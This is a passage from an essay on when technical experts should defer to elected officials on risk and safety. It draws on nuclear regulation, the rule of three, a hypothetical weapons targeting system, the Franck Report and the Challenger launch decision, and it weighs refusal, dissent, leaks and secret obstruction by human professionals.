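A standard reply to all these exceptions is that experts who decide for themselves when officials have failed will decide in their own favour. The record of central bankers gives this worry some support. Van 't Klooster cites data on 20 central banks in developed countries between 1950 and 2000, where 47 percent of board members had never worked outside finance or bureaucracy. Members from finance preferred higher interest rates than those from government. The finance industry has a particular interest in preventing inflation because it reduces the value of financial assets. The bankers may have sincerely believed that higher rates served the public, which would make the bias harder for them to notice.

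Officials can also be biased in their own favour. In October 2026, the White House set up a committee to investigate Lisa Cook of the Federal Reserve. According to PBS News' *Lawyers for Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook say White House hearing set up* (2026), her lawyers called the committee "demonstrably biased". ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026) reported in November that she had declined to appear before it. Whether or not the allegations are true, neither Cook nor an administration that wants to remove her is well placed to judge them impartially.

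Whoever claims that an official has failed should not also have the power to decide what happens next. Hardoš (2014), in *'Expert Review'*, compares experts' contribution to policy with judicial review, in which courts check whether laws are constitutional. Experts can hold a decision to a factual standard that does not depend on a vote, while democratic institutions check that the experts are reliable and open about their methods. Something similar could work for values. An expert who thinks an official has lost the right to decide should say which body ought to decide instead, give it her evidence, disclose what she stands to gain, and accept its answer even if it sides with the official. She would gain much less from a self-serving accusation, because she could not replace the official's values with her own. What she may do before that body decides is a separate question.

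If the courts have upheld a racist law, or the people harmed have not been born yet, someone has to judge without a higher authority. Heath's restriction to clear injustices helps, and so does asking people outside the expert's field and employer whether they see the same injustice. If only those who would benefit from disobeying can see it, the expert should probably defer.

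## Who should judge whether a technology is safe enough?

An engineer may say that a reactor or a weapon is not safe even when nobody disputes the official's right to decide. The deference thesis covers this judgement only if it is a value judgement, in which case the engineer should leave it to the official. Usually it is both a technical judgement and a value judgement, because people use the word "safe" to say both how large a danger is and whether it is too large.

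The American science-policy scholar William Lowrance (1976), in *Of acceptable risk*, separated measuring risk from judging safety. Measuring a risk means estimating how likely a harm is and how severe it would be, which is empirical work. Judging something safe means deciding that its risks are acceptable. On this account safety cannot be measured, and the same ladder may be safe enough for a fire crew but not for a nursery. Harold Davis (1976) wrote in a *Physics Today* editorial about the book that only people with technical training can estimate such risks definitively, and should do so to help others choose rationally.

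Official reports can easily blur the distinction between these two activities, which Mayo (1985) calls hazard assessment and hazard evaluation. Mayo's example is the contraceptive pill. Studies had suggested that any harm from the pill was very rare. In 1966, a committee advising the US Food and Drug Administration found "no adequate scientific data" proving the pill unsafe. The committee appeared to be summarising the studies, but it was also assuming that the pill should stay on sale until someone proved it dangerous. The follow-up report in 1969 explicitly considered the pill's benefits as well.

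### What "not safe" can mean

Anyone who calls a technology unsafe has taken a position on at least six questions, perhaps without noticing.

| Question | Who should answer it |
|---|---|
| What can go wrong? | Mostly experts |
| How often will it go wrong? | Experts |
| How bad would it be? | Experts on the damage, officials on how much each kind matters |
| Who would bear the harm? | Experts on who is exposed, officials on whether that is fair |
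| What would people gain? | Experts on the size of the benefits, officials on their worth |
| How much risk should we accept? | Officials |

Only two questions about safety clearly belong to one group. Experts should estimate how often a harm will occur, and elected officials should decide whether the risk is acceptable. Listing what can go wrong depends partly on what people count as a harm. For example, an engineer who assesses a camera network for fires and electrical faults may never think to include the loss of privacy.

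Severity is hard to divide between experts and officials. A factory where small accidents kill an average of one worker a year has the same expected death toll as a factory with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an explosion that would kill 1,000 people. But the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which then regulated British nuclear sites, observed in *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1992) that people take many deaths in a single accident more seriously than the same number of separate deaths. HSE thought this was partly because a large accident also disrupts society and raises questions about who was responsible. As with Dahl's two nuclear strategies, comparing expected deaths does not settle which risk is worse.

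It also matters who bears the risk. In *The Epistemology of Technological Risk*, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson points out that exposing yourself to a danger to earn a fortune is different from exposing someone else to it. Even if the risk is equally large in both cases, it may not be equally acceptable. HSE gives the example of a dam, which endangers the people living near it while people further away share the benefits.

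Experts' assumptions can affect several of these answers at once, as in the dioxin studies. Lynn (1986) cites a US National Academy of Sciences committee that wanted a board to make such assumptions and their policy consequences explicit.

### A targeting system with a 0.5 percent error rate

Suppose a defence ministry wants to use a system that selects targets for missile strikes. All the figures are invented. The engineers estimate that it selects the wrong target in 0.5 percent of engagements, but their tests were limited, and the true rate could plausibly be between 0.1 and 2 percent. The ministry expects 1,000 engagements.

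| Error rate | Expected wrongful strikes in 1,000 engagements |
|---|---|
| 0.1% (low end) | 1 |
| 0.5% (best estimate) | 5 |
| 2% (high end) | 20 |

Even if the true rate is exactly 0.5 percent, the number of wrongful strikes will vary by chance, usually between 1 and 10.

The engineers are responsible for estimating the rate of wrongful strikes and its range. If the minister finds 20 wrongful strikes embarrassing, he can pay for more tests to narrow the range, but he can't ask the engineers to lower its upper end. He and his colleagues are responsible for deciding whether 5 wrongful strikes, with a real possibility of 20, are tolerable given what the system would achieve. An engineer may believe that even one is too many and say so publicly, but her knowledge of sensors doesn't give that opinion special weight.

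To decide this sensibly, the minister needs to know what would happen without the system. Suppose 1 percent of strikes under the existing method are wrongful, or 10 in every 1,000. The new system would halve that rate, to 5 in every 1,000. But if it also makes strikes so quick and cheap that the military carries out 3,000 instead of 1,000, the expected number of wrongful strikes rises from 10 to 15. The engineers can do this calculation, but the number of strikes depends on policy. The people at risk are also likely to be foreigners with no vote, which weakens the minister's claim to decide how much danger they should face.

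Engineers and officials should both help define what counts as an error. The 0.5 percent figure covers only strikes on the wrong target. Suppose that in another 1.5 percent of engagements the system selects the right target but the missile also kills bystanders. Counting those strikes as errors would raise the expected number from 5 to 20, even though the system performs the same. Whether to count them is a legal and moral question, so officials should have the larger say. But engineers know which events the test equipment can record, and they may notice that a proposed definition leaves out a common type of failure. As with the dioxin slides, officials could settle the definition before the tests begin.

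The same is true of test conditions. Suppose the system errs in 0.2 percent of engagements in open desert and 3.2 percent in cities. If nine in ten engagements take place in the desert, the overall rate is 0.5 percent:

> 0.9 × 0.2% + 0.1 × 3.2% = 0.5%

A reliability claim is about how often a system will fail at a stated task under stated conditions. If the minister moves the system from the desert to a city, the engineers' original claim no longer applies, even if it was true. If half of the engagements take place in cities, the expected number of wrongful strikes in 1,000 engagements rises from 5 to 17. Only the military knows where it intends to fight, while the engineers are better placed to judge whether smoke, rain or tall buildings will interfere with the sensors.

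### How many tests are enough?

Engineers often hope to show that a failure is very rare by running many tests in which it never happens. The rule of three gives a quick estimate of how much such tests establish. If a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives

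> (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so for small *p*, *p* ≈ 3/*n*

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. So *n* trials without a failure put the failure rate below about 3/*n* with 95 percent confidence. This means that if the true rate were 3/*n* or higher, so clean a run would happen at most about one time in twenty.

By this rule, 300 trials without a failure put the failure rate below 1 in 100, and 3,000 put it below 1 in 1,000. To show that a system fails less than once in a million trials, engineers need about 3 million trials without a failure, which would take 82 years at 100 trials a day. One failure would raise the number needed to about 4.7 million.

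To show that the targeting system errs in less than 0.5 percent of engagements, the engineers would need about 600 trials without an error. A system that errs in exactly 0.5 percent of engagements would pass that test only about 5 percent of the time, so a system usually has to be considerably better than the standard to pass. The trials must also resemble real use, so 600 error-free trials in the desert show little about how the system would perform in cities. Simulation can provide millions of trials cheaply, but how much they show depends on how accurate the simulator is.

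HSE applied similar reasoning to the software that shuts down reactors in an emergency. Engineers could not feasibly test every possible combination of inputs, and in 1992 HSE thought that the lowest failure rate anyone could justifiably claim was about 1 in 10,000 each time the software had to act. HSE allowed the software but insisted that modern plants back it up with a simpler hardwired system. A government may want more reliability than engineers can demonstrate, but it cannot be confident that it has it.

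The minister may decide that the targeting system is needed urgently and that 300 trials are enough, provided he understands that even a perfect result would not rule out an error rate of up to about 1 percent. He may also choose whether to ask for 95 or 99 percent confidence, since that choice is about how cautious to be, but the engineers decide what the trials have shown.

### Questions that science cannot answer

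In *Science and trans-science* (1972), the American nuclear physicist Alvin Weinberg coined the term "trans-scientific" for questions that can be asked of science but cannot be answered by it. Some are about values, such as which field of research deserves the most money, but the important ones for safety are factual questions that nobody can settle in practice.

Weinberg's main example was the genetic effect of low doses of radiation. Experiments at high doses showed that 30 roentgens of X-rays doubled the mutation rate in mice. If the effect is proportional to the dose, then 150 millirems, roughly the yearly dose that standard-setting bodies allowed for the public, would raise the rate by half a percent. To confirm this directly, researchers would need about 8 billion mice for 95 percent confidence, or 195 million for 60 percent. Indirect evidence suggested that the effect might grow with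 the square of the dose, which would make it far smaller at low doses, but Weinberg did not consider that evidence definitive.

His other main example was the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident, which engineers had put at about 1 in 10 million per reactor per year. Checking that figure directly would require running 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years, and even then engineers would expect only one accident. By the rule of three, confirming that the rate was below 1 in 10 million would take about 30,000 years without an accident at the same 1,000 reactors.

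Engineers reach such figures by multiplying the probabilities of individual failures, which they can measure. They draw a tree of what might fail and estimate the probability of each branch. In a simplified example from HSE, a reactor's main water pumps fail once in 100 years, and its shutdown system fails once in 100,000 times it has to act. The chance of both failing together is 1 in 10 million per year. The calculation works only if the two failures are independent. If a fire could disable both at once, the real risk would be much higher. The tree also leaves out any failure that nobody has thought of. HSE acknowledged that such gaps were always possible, and warned readers not to take a figure like 1 in a million literally.

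Weinberg thought scientists had a duty to say where science ends. For example, everyone agreed that if all the safety rods in a boiling water reactor failed just as its turbine stopped, it would cause a catastrophe unless the plant had further safeguards. But qualified experts disagreed about whether all the rods could fail together, and no feasible study could show who was right. Weinberg proposed handling such questions through politics and adversarial hearings, in which opposing experts cross-examine each other before a licensing board. He thought hearings were a poor way to find scientific truth but a good way to make experts admit what they did not know. He also thought public debate had made American reactors safer than Soviet ones, which until shortly before he wrote had been built without containment shells.

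A letter to the journal *Minerva*, also titled *Science and Trans-Science*, objected that Weinberg had mixed questions science can never answer with questions it cannot answer yet. The difference matters to an official because, if more research could settle a question within a few years, he can reasonably wait for the result or approve the technology provisionally. If no research ever could, waiting means deciding to do without the technology. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (Fry, 2025) argues that some harms from AI have no calculable probability, which makes it difficult to set numerical risk thresholds for AI models.

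Whether all the safety rods can fail together is a trans-scientific question, which experts cannot answer, but it is still a question of fact that officials cannot settle by voting. Officials should instead decide what to do while the answer is unknown. They can require a backup system, put the burden of proof on the manufacturer, or go ahead and accept the uncertainty. Experts' opinions on the factual question still deserve more weight than a minister's, because experts know a lot about rods and past failures, but experts should present these views as opinions.

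Engineers can sometimes make the question less important. Weinberg noted that new reactors emitted a hundredth or less of the radiation that the original American rules allowed. Nobody yet knew the effect of the permitted dose, but there was much less reason to argue about it.

### Limits set in numbers

Governments rarely say how many deaths they will accept from a technology. Nuclear power is an exception, partly because the public has demanded answers.

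In 1986, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted safety goals for nuclear power plants. A plant should add no significant risk to the lives and health of people nearby, and its risks to society should be comparable to or lower than those of other ways of generating electricity. To quantify these aims, the NRC said that an average nearby resident's risk of being killed promptly by a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 percent of the risk of death from all other accidents. The local population's risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1 percent of the risk from all other causes. At US death rates of the time, these goals allowed roughly 1 prompt death per 2 million people a year and 1 cancer death per 500,000.

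The five commissioners who set these goals were appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate, and Congress had made the commission responsible for licensing reactors, so their authority on values was delegated. According to a later NRC staff paper, the policy statement was not a regulation, though it influenced how the agency wrote and applied its rules. The goals did not cover the environment, the safety of workers or the security of nuclear material, so a plant could meet both figures and still face serious objections.

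The British limits began with a public inquiry into a proposed reactor, Sizewell B. Sir Frank Layfield, who led it, recommended in 1986 that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable risk, because he thought public opinion should underlie the evaluation of risk. HSE published a first version for comment in 1988 and revised it in 1992, after Michael Barnes's inquiry into a proposed power station at Hinkley Point.

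| Annual risk of death | How HSE classified it in 1992 |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | The most that workers in any industry should face, apart from fairly exceptional groups |
| 1 in 10,000 | The most that any member of the public should face from a large industrial plant |
| 1 in 100,000 | The benchmark for the public near a new nuclear power station |
| 1 in 1 million | Broadly acceptable |

HSE called a risk "tolerable" if people would live with it for the sake of a benefit while trying to reduce it, and "acceptable" if they would take it more or less as it was. Operators whose risk fell between the limit and the broadly acceptable level therefore had to keep reducing it until any further reduction would cost grossly more than it was worth.

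HSE based the figures largely on risks that people already ran. About 1 in 1,000 was the most that large groups of workers ordinarily accepted, although fishermen and a few small groups such as divers faced more. The limit for the public was ten times stricter because workers choose their risk to some extent, while neighbours of a plant do not. It matched the average risk of dying in a traffic accident. These comparisons make the figures easier to understand but do not show that they are right. A miner may accept a dangerous job because there is no other work nearby, and people who tolerate deaths on the roads may still object to the same number of deaths from a reactor.

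Unelected officials wrote the document. A commission representing employers, employees, local authorities and the public oversaw HSE, and a minister appointed the commission's chairman. Parliament had imposed the duty to reduce risk through the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974. HSE normally decided on nuclear licences without interference from ministers, but it wrote that decisions about tolerability were "not matters for experts alone", and left Parliament and the public to weigh the benefits of nuclear power against its risks. HSE later built on the same approach in its general guidance for other industries, according to its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*.

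This division of labour has recently become controversial. A taskforce led by the economist John Fingleton argued in the *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* that the government, "not individual regulators", must define the national standard for tolerable risk. The UK government accepted the principle of all the taskforce's recommendations. In *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), it said it would keep HSE's framework and the legal dose limits, but ask an expert panel to define the framework's terms for the nuclear industry. It also promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in law and to let the current regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), consider national security, climate and economic growth.

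Defining "grossly disproportionate" in law would move a value judgement towards elected officials, as the deference thesis recommends. Letting the regulator consider economic growth could do the opposite, because unelected inspectors might then have to weigh jobs against safety. The panel was due to report by June 2026, but by the end of September some clarifications of risk definitions were more than 90 days late (Wangmo, *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*, 2026). The ONR meanwhile asked the public to comment on its revised safety principles, which it expected to publish in December (nuclear-news, *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles*, 2026).

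The UK government also objected to the ONR's target of 0.02 millisieverts a year for the public's radiation dose from nuclear sites, because the average person in the UK receives 2.6 millisieverts a year from all sources. The target can be derived from HSE's value judgement that an added risk of 1 in a million is broadly acceptable, and the factual assumption that risk is proportional to dose. HSE estimated that a dose of 100 millisieverts adds about 5 in 1,000 to a person's risk of fatal cancer, so under that assumption 0.02 millisieverts would add about 1 in a million. Weinberg thought nobody could directly test whether risk is proportional to dose at such low doses.

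The government said the target leads regulators to demand upgrades that have "no health benefits". But it also said it would keep the model in which risk is proportional to dose, and under that model any reduction in dose has some benefit, however small. A minister is entitled to decide that the benefit is too small to justify the cost, but whether there is any benefit is a technical question.

### Accepting a risk and certifying safety

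An official with proper authority can accept a known risk. If a defence minister has been told that a targeting system will probably cause 5 wrongful strikes and might cause 20, he can lawfully authorise its use where the laws of war permit, and the engineers should treat that as the decision in force. But if he announces that the system errs in less than 0.1 percent of engagements, he is making a factual claim about its reliability, and his authority has no bearing on whether that claim is true.

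The minister also cannot oblige an engineer to certify the system. To certify a system is to state that, in one's own professional judgement, the evidence shows it meets a standard. Deferring to the minister does not require her to believe something because he says it, and if she signs a certificate she does not believe, she makes a false statement. The certificate would mislead commanders, who take her signature as evidence that someone competent has checked the system. It would also make it harder for voters to hold the minister responsible, because a wrongful strike would look like the engineers' mistake.

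She can, however, certify a system against a standard she dislikes. If the minister sets the maximum error rate at 2 percent, she may think this is appallingly high, but she can truthfully certify that her estimated range does not exceed it. If he sets the maximum at 1 percent, she cannot certify the system, because her range extends to 2 percent. The minister could then pay for more tests, relax the standard, or waive it in his own name. This leaves open whether she should help in any other way, and what she may do if he pressures her, as managers pressured engineers before the launch of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

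Engineers can abuse this freedom. If the law requires a certificate before anyone can use a system, an engineer who morally opposes the system could keep saying that the evidence is not good enough. If the standard is trans-scientific, meaning that no practical amount of testing could show that the system meets it, she could do this indefinitely. An engineer who demands proof of a one-in-a-million error rate, knowing that it would take 3 million trials, has made the minister's value judgement for him and presented it as a finding. She should therefore say which standard the system has failed to meet, how much testing would be needed to show that it meets it, and how long that would take.

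The minister can then waive the standard if he thinks the need is great enough. The waiver should state the estimated rate, the range and the conditions of the tests, so that later readers can tell what the engineers found and what he decided.

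## What may an expert do after being overruled?

Suppose the minister approves the targeting system even though it may cause 20 wrongful strikes, and the engineer thinks he is badly wrong. If he has the authority to accept that risk, she should leave the decision with him, but she can still respond in several ways. The table lists them roughly in order of how much they interfere with his decision.

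| Response | Does the official still decide? |
|---|---|
| Advise in private | Yes, because he can ignore the advice |
| Dissent on the record | Yes, and other people can later see who decided what |
| Warn the public | Yes, provided the warning is honest and reveals no secrets |
| Refuse to take part | Yes, if somebody else can do the work |
| Resign | Yes, on the same condition, though he loses all her work instead of one task |
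| Leak secret information | Only partly, because she overrides his decision to keep it secret |
| Obstruct in secret | No, because she is changing the policy without his knowledge |

How much an expert influences a decision is different from how much he interferes with it. A public warning from a famous engineer may change the policy more than a dozen resignations would, but if it works by persuading the minister or his voters, they still make the decision.

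### Objecting openly

Thirteen former US defence secretaries and chairmen of the Joint Chiefs of Staff signed *To Support and Defend* (War on the Rocks, 2022), an open letter on civilian control of the armed forces. They wrote that civilian leaders have "the right to be wrong", so officers should voice their doubts and suggest alternatives, then carry out any legal order, and the civilians must take responsibility for the results. This is close to Weber's rule for civil servants. In another War on the Rocks article, an officer argued that senior officers are not automatons and may sometimes be obliged to disobey even a legal order. He said this argument provoked "a storm of protest". Requiring obedience to every legal order is easier to defend for soldiers than for other experts, because an army that chooses which orders to follow endangers any elected government.

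British civil servants receive similar advice. *No! Minister*, a chapter of a guide to their work, gives "nothing" as the short answer to what they should do about a policy they profoundly disagree with. It also tells them to keep careful records so that they can later show they gave a warning.

For public spending, the British government has turned such records into a formal procedure. Each department has an accounting officer, a senior official who checks whether major proposals meet the Treasury's standards. *Ministerial Directions*, the government's collection of these cases, explains that an officer who thinks a proposal falls short should first try to resolve the problem with the minister. If the minister still wants to go ahead, the officer asks for a written direction, which the government normally publishes. One such direction concerned the withdrawal of old Pacer trains. The Institute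 for Government says the officer then carries out the decision, while the minister bears responsibility for it. The procedure helps voters hold the minister to account, and its only drawback for the minister is the embarrassment of signing.

A public warning can help voters in the same way, since they cannot judge a decision without knowing its risks. But if everything important about the decision is secret, an expert may have nobody to warn except the officials who have already overruled her.

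### The Franck Report

On 1 June 1945, the Interim Committee, which advised President Truman on the atomic bomb, concluded that the United States should use it on Japan as soon as possible and without warning. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017), the physicist Arthur Compton reported this to the Manhattan Project's laboratory in Chicago. Seven scientists there, led by James Franck, formed their own committee and finished a secret report on 11 June.

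Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945), in *The Franck Report*, wrote that they did "not presume to speak authoritatively" on national and international policy. But they knew of a grave danger that almost nobody else had heard of, and thought this gave them a duty to speak. Their main argument was roughly this:

1. Scientists in other countries understand the basic physics, so those countries could build atomic bombs within a few years.
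2. A larger American stockpile would not protect American cities from a surprise attack.
3. The best protection is therefore an international agreement to control nuclear weapons.
4. An unannounced attack on Japan would destroy the trust that such an agreement needs.
5. So an unannounced attack is "inadvisable".

The Franck Report proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, before representatives of the United Nations. It said the United States might still use the bomb on Japan later if the United Nations and the American public approved, perhaps after an ultimatum.

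The first premise was a technical judgement that these scientists were unusually well placed to make. The fourth was a forecast about foreign governments, which physicists had no special training to make. The conclusion also depended on a value judgement, that a lasting agreement mattered more than whatever the attack might achieve in the war. Franck and his colleagues were fairly careful to address the argument to people who considered an agreement the most important goal and believed it was achievable. For people who thought an agreement was unlikely, they added a separate argument, that keeping the bomb secret for longer would extend the American lead in an arms race. They asked for "the highest political leadership" to weigh the question, instead of leaving it to the military.

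The Interim Committee also had a Scientific Panel of Compton, Ernest Lawrence, Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi. On 16 June, Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945) reported in *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* that scientists disagreed about how the bomb should first be used. The panel recommended telling Britain, Russia, France and China about the work before the bomb was used. But they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war, and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". They then wrote that they had "no claim to special competence" in solving the political, social and military problems that atomic power raised.

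Both groups disclaimed authority and then gave political advice, which is compatible with letting officials decide. The panel's advice is harder to reconcile with its disclaimer, because whether an alternative is "acceptable" is a value judgement, and the panel didn't give its reasons for that judgement. Even the factual question of whether a demonstration would make Japan surrender was mostly about Japanese leaders. The physicists could have kept to their own subject by estimating how impressive a demonstration would look, how likely the bomb was to fail in front of observers, and how soon another would be ready. The Interim Committee agreed with the panel on 21 June, according to a government history published by OSTI, the US Department of Energy's scientific information office. The US dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki that August.

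The Chicago scientists had kept their objections within secret channels. According to Wikipedia's *Franck Report*, the public could not read them until early 1946, and Manhattan Project officials insisted on censoring some passages. Voters and most of Congress therefore had no chance to consider the argument before the attack. Leaking the report in June would have informed them, but it would also have settled the question that the scientists wanted political leaders to decide, because the government could not have used the bomb without warning once newspapers had described it.

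### When does a refusal become a veto?

A refusal leaves others free to go ahead, while a veto stops them. An expert has only refused if the official could carry out the decision without her, in time for it to serve its purpose and without an unreasonable burden.

The main argument for allowing refusals is that democracy gives officials the right to decide what the government does, but does not require any particular person to do the work. If an engineer declines to join the targeting project and another takes her place, the minister still gets his system, and nobody has to do work they think is wrong.

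Some scholars of public administration allow less than this. Roberts describes their "ethic of neutrality", under which career officials must carry out their orders or resign if their conscience forbids it. Brown University's *Beyond "Obey or Resign"* notes that many ethicists find that choice too stark. For example, an official who objects to one task could ask for different work, and the department would keep a useful employee.

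A threat to resign can also change a policy. When the Reagan administration planned to give officials lie detector tests, US secretary of state George Shultz publicly threatened to resign, which helped to change the plan. The threat put pressure on Reagan but was not a veto, because Reagan could have let him go. Shultz also objected to selling arms to Iran in exchange for hostages, but did not threaten to resign over that. The political theorists Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson, quoted by Brown University, criticised him for making the threat only when his personal honour was at stake.

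A refusal can become a veto in at least three ways, most obviously when nobody can replace the person who refuses. If only one epidemiologist understands the ministry's forecasting model, the ministry may have no forecasts for months after she stops work. She need not run the model forever, but she should give notice and explain the model to a successor. If she refuses even that, she is using her position to block the policy.

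Whether an expert may withdraw also depends on timing. An anaesthetist may decline to take part in an operation she objects to, and the hospital can find another. If she walks out halfway through, the surgeon cannot replace her in time, and the patient may die. By starting the work, she led others to rely on her. An expert who develops doubts partway through an operation should therefore usually continue until someone can take over, unless continuing would be a serious crime or cause worse harm than stopping.

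A hidden refusal also works as a veto, even if thousands of other people could do the expert's job. Suppose a school inspector disagrees with the reopening rules and files reports on visits she never made. The minister can't replace her because he doesn't know she has refused.

The argument from replaceability is weaker when a whole profession refuses. If every qualified engineer declines to work on the targeting system, each has left the others free to do it, but together they have blocked a lawful policy that voters' representatives chose.

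How likely this is depends on how many experts there are and whether they act together. Suppose that ten engineers could do the work, that one is enough, and that each independently has a 50 percent chance of refusing. The chance that all ten refuse is

> 0.5^10 ≈ 0.001

or about 1 in 1,000. If the ten agree to act as a bloc and the bloc has the same 50 percent chance of refusing, the chance of stopping the policy is 1 in 2. But if each engineer has a 90 percent chance of refusing, all ten will refuse about 35 percent of the time, even without any coordination.

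If the engineers refuse separately, the minister learns that almost nobody who understands the system is willing to build it, which gives him a reason to reconsider. He can also offer better pay or train new people. An organised boycott is harder to reconcile with deference because its purpose is to take the decision away from him, and its organisers may pressure colleagues who would have agreed to do the work.

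American competition law draws a similar line. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) once forbade its members to compete on price. According to Justia's summary of the 1978 Supreme Court case, the society argued that price competition would lead to inferior engineering and endanger the public. The courts rejected this defence. NSPE's *Code of Ethics for Engineers* states in a closing note that engineers and firms may still "individually refuse to bid". The case was about prices, so it does not establish that a boycott on grounds of conscience is wrong. But the ban also protected engineers' fees, which illustrates why a profession's claim to be protecting the public needs outside scrutiny.

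Finally, officials sometimes give experts a veto on purpose, as when they require an engineer's certificate before anyone may use a machine.

### The decision to launch Challenger

NASA required the companies that built the space shuttle to certify in writing that their parts were ready to fly. Morton Thiokol made the booster rockets, whose joints were sealed with rubber O-rings. In July 1985, one of its engineers, Roger Boisjoly, warned in a memo that the seals could fail in cold weather and cause "a catastrophe of the highest order" (*National newspapers remember the late rocket engineer Roger Boisjoly*, Physics Today). On 27 January 1986, the day before Challenger's launch, forecasters expected the temperature to fall as low as 18°F (−8°C) overnight.

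The report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reconstructs that evening from testimony. Thiokol's engineers told NASA by telephone that a cold O-ring would seal its joint more slowly. Boisjoly later compared this to pushing a brick rather than a sponge into a crack. On the coldest previous launch, when the rings were at 53°F (12°C), soot had blown past the first ring in some joints. Robert Lund, the company's vice president of engineering, therefore recommended not launching below 53°F.

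NASA's managers had some reasonable objections. Soot had also leaked on a launch at 75°F, though Boisjoly said there was much less of it. The engineers could not say how much more likely a failure would be in the cold. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, complained that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule the night before a launch, after 24 flights without one. Another NASA manager, George Hardy, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch over Thiokol's objection, so the company could still stop the launch.

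Thiokol then asked for five minutes to confer in private but took about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson argued against launching until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, a senior vice president, said the company had to make a management decision and asked Lund to take off his "engineering hat" and put on his "management hat". Four managers, including Lund, then reversed the recommendation. The Commission concluded that they did so at NASA's urging and "to accommodate a major customer".

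Lund said he changed his mind because the burden of proof had switched. Before earlier launches, Thiokol had to convince NASA that the boosters were ready. That evening, the company's staff came to believe they had to prove that the boosters would fail. "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work," Lund said.

To use invented figures, the usual rule might be to launch only if the joints are at least 99 percent likely to hold, and the reversed rule to cancel only if they are at least 99 percent likely to fail. If the probability that they will hold is between 1 and 99 percent, the launch is delayed under the first rule and goes ahead under the second. The engineers' evidence fell somewhere in that range, so whoever chose the rule decided whether the shuttle launched. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, noted that the reversed standard was impossible to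 meet, because five of the seals held on the day and any "proof" that they would all fail would have been wrong.

The Commission's own criticism of a reversed burden of proof was about a different warning, from Rockwell, which built the orbiter. Rockwell had told NASA that it could not assure a safe flight because of ice on the launch pad. The Commission thought NASA "appeared to be requiring a contractor to prove that it was not safe", but also found Rockwell's advice ambiguous. One NASA engineer said the advice had not sounded like Rockwell's usual way of saying no.

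Allan McDonald, who ran Thiokol's booster programme, was with the NASA managers in Florida. The Salt Lake Tribune (2021) reported that he declined to sign the letter approving the launch, and his supervisor signed it instead. On this account, McDonald could refuse to approve the launch but could not prevent it. Mulloy, however, testified that he knew of no request for McDonald's signature, and that the supervisor, Joe Kilminster, signed all such documents. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people on board.

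Boisjoly told the Commission that he would never take away management's right to decide after hearing an engineer's advice. He was right that deciding was not his job, but the people with authority over the launch never got to weigh his objection. Hardy recalled that when a NASA manager asked whether anyone on the call disagreed with the new recommendation, nobody spoke. McDonald objected again afterwards, and NASA staff told him they would pass on his concerns. Yet four senior officials, including the launch director, testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections. The launch director said he would have waited for 53°F if he had known. He had the benefit of hindsight, but the Commission also thought a launch would have been highly unlikely if the decision-makers had known all the facts.

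If NASA's leaders had knowingly accepted the risk to keep to the schedule, engineers would have had some reason to defer to that decision. Instead, managers presented a disputed technical judgement as settled. An engineer who telephoned the launch director that night would have given him the chance to decide whether to accept the risk.

### What engineering codes require

The current NSPE code, revised in 2019, requires engineers to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public". If someone overrules an engineer's judgement in circumstances that endanger life or property, she must notify her employer or client "and such other authority as may be appropriate". She may approve only documents that conform to the applicable standards. If a client insists that she sign plans that do not conform, she must "notify the proper authorities and withdraw from further service on the project".

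These rules require the engineer to report the danger and, if the plans breach engineering standards, to refuse further work. They do not require her to sabotage the project or to prevent another engineer from taking it over. If the targeting system meets the minister's 2 percent standard and she simply thinks that standard is too lax, the rules do not require her to leave, though she may choose to.

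The code is less clear about how far an engineer should go if nobody listens. In one case, an engineer told a town supervisor about a danger to the public, and the supervisor did nothing. NSPE's ethics board wrote that there was "no black and white standard" for such cases. The code also forbids engineers to reveal a client's confidential information without consent, unless the law or the code itself allows it. In another case, the board said that engineers should read the confidentiality rule together with their duty to protect the public. This suggests that a serious enough danger can justify telling a public authority, but it does not give an engineer general permission to send a client's files to a newspaper.

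### Leaks and secret obstruction

Someone who leaks a document overrides a decision about secrecy, which officials or the legislature had a right to make. How much else she overrides depends on when she leaks it. A leak about the atomic bomb in June 1945 would have blocked an attack that depended on surprise. A leak after the event cannot reverse the decision, but it may help voters judge it. According to *The Salt Lake Tribune*, Reagan had told the head of the Challenger commission to make sure NASA looked good. The commission began to press NASA officials harder after the *New York Times* received leaked evidence that concerns about the O-rings went back months.

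The person leaking still chooses alone what the public should know, and may misjudge the harm. It is usually better to take the evidence to someone with the authority to examine it, such as a court, an inspector or a legislative committee. McDonald did something like this at a closed hearing twelve days after the accident. NPR's *Remembering Allan McDonald* describes how he heard a NASA official say that Thiokol had had some concerns but approved the launch. He then stood up and told the commission that the company had first recommended, in writing, not launching below 53°F.

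Secret obstruction is the hardest response to defend. An official who quietly loses files or slows down a programme makes a political value judgement that nobody can challenge, and voters will blame the minister for the results. In *The Bureaucratic Vocation*, du Gay relays a warning about civil servants who might undercut the Trump administration from within: a culture of bureaucratic autonomy cannot be switched on "at the press of a button", and people who want it must also accept it when their own side governs. The case is different if the elected official has lost his claim to deference. Someone who secretly helps refugees escape a murderous government has no duty to tell that government what she is doing.

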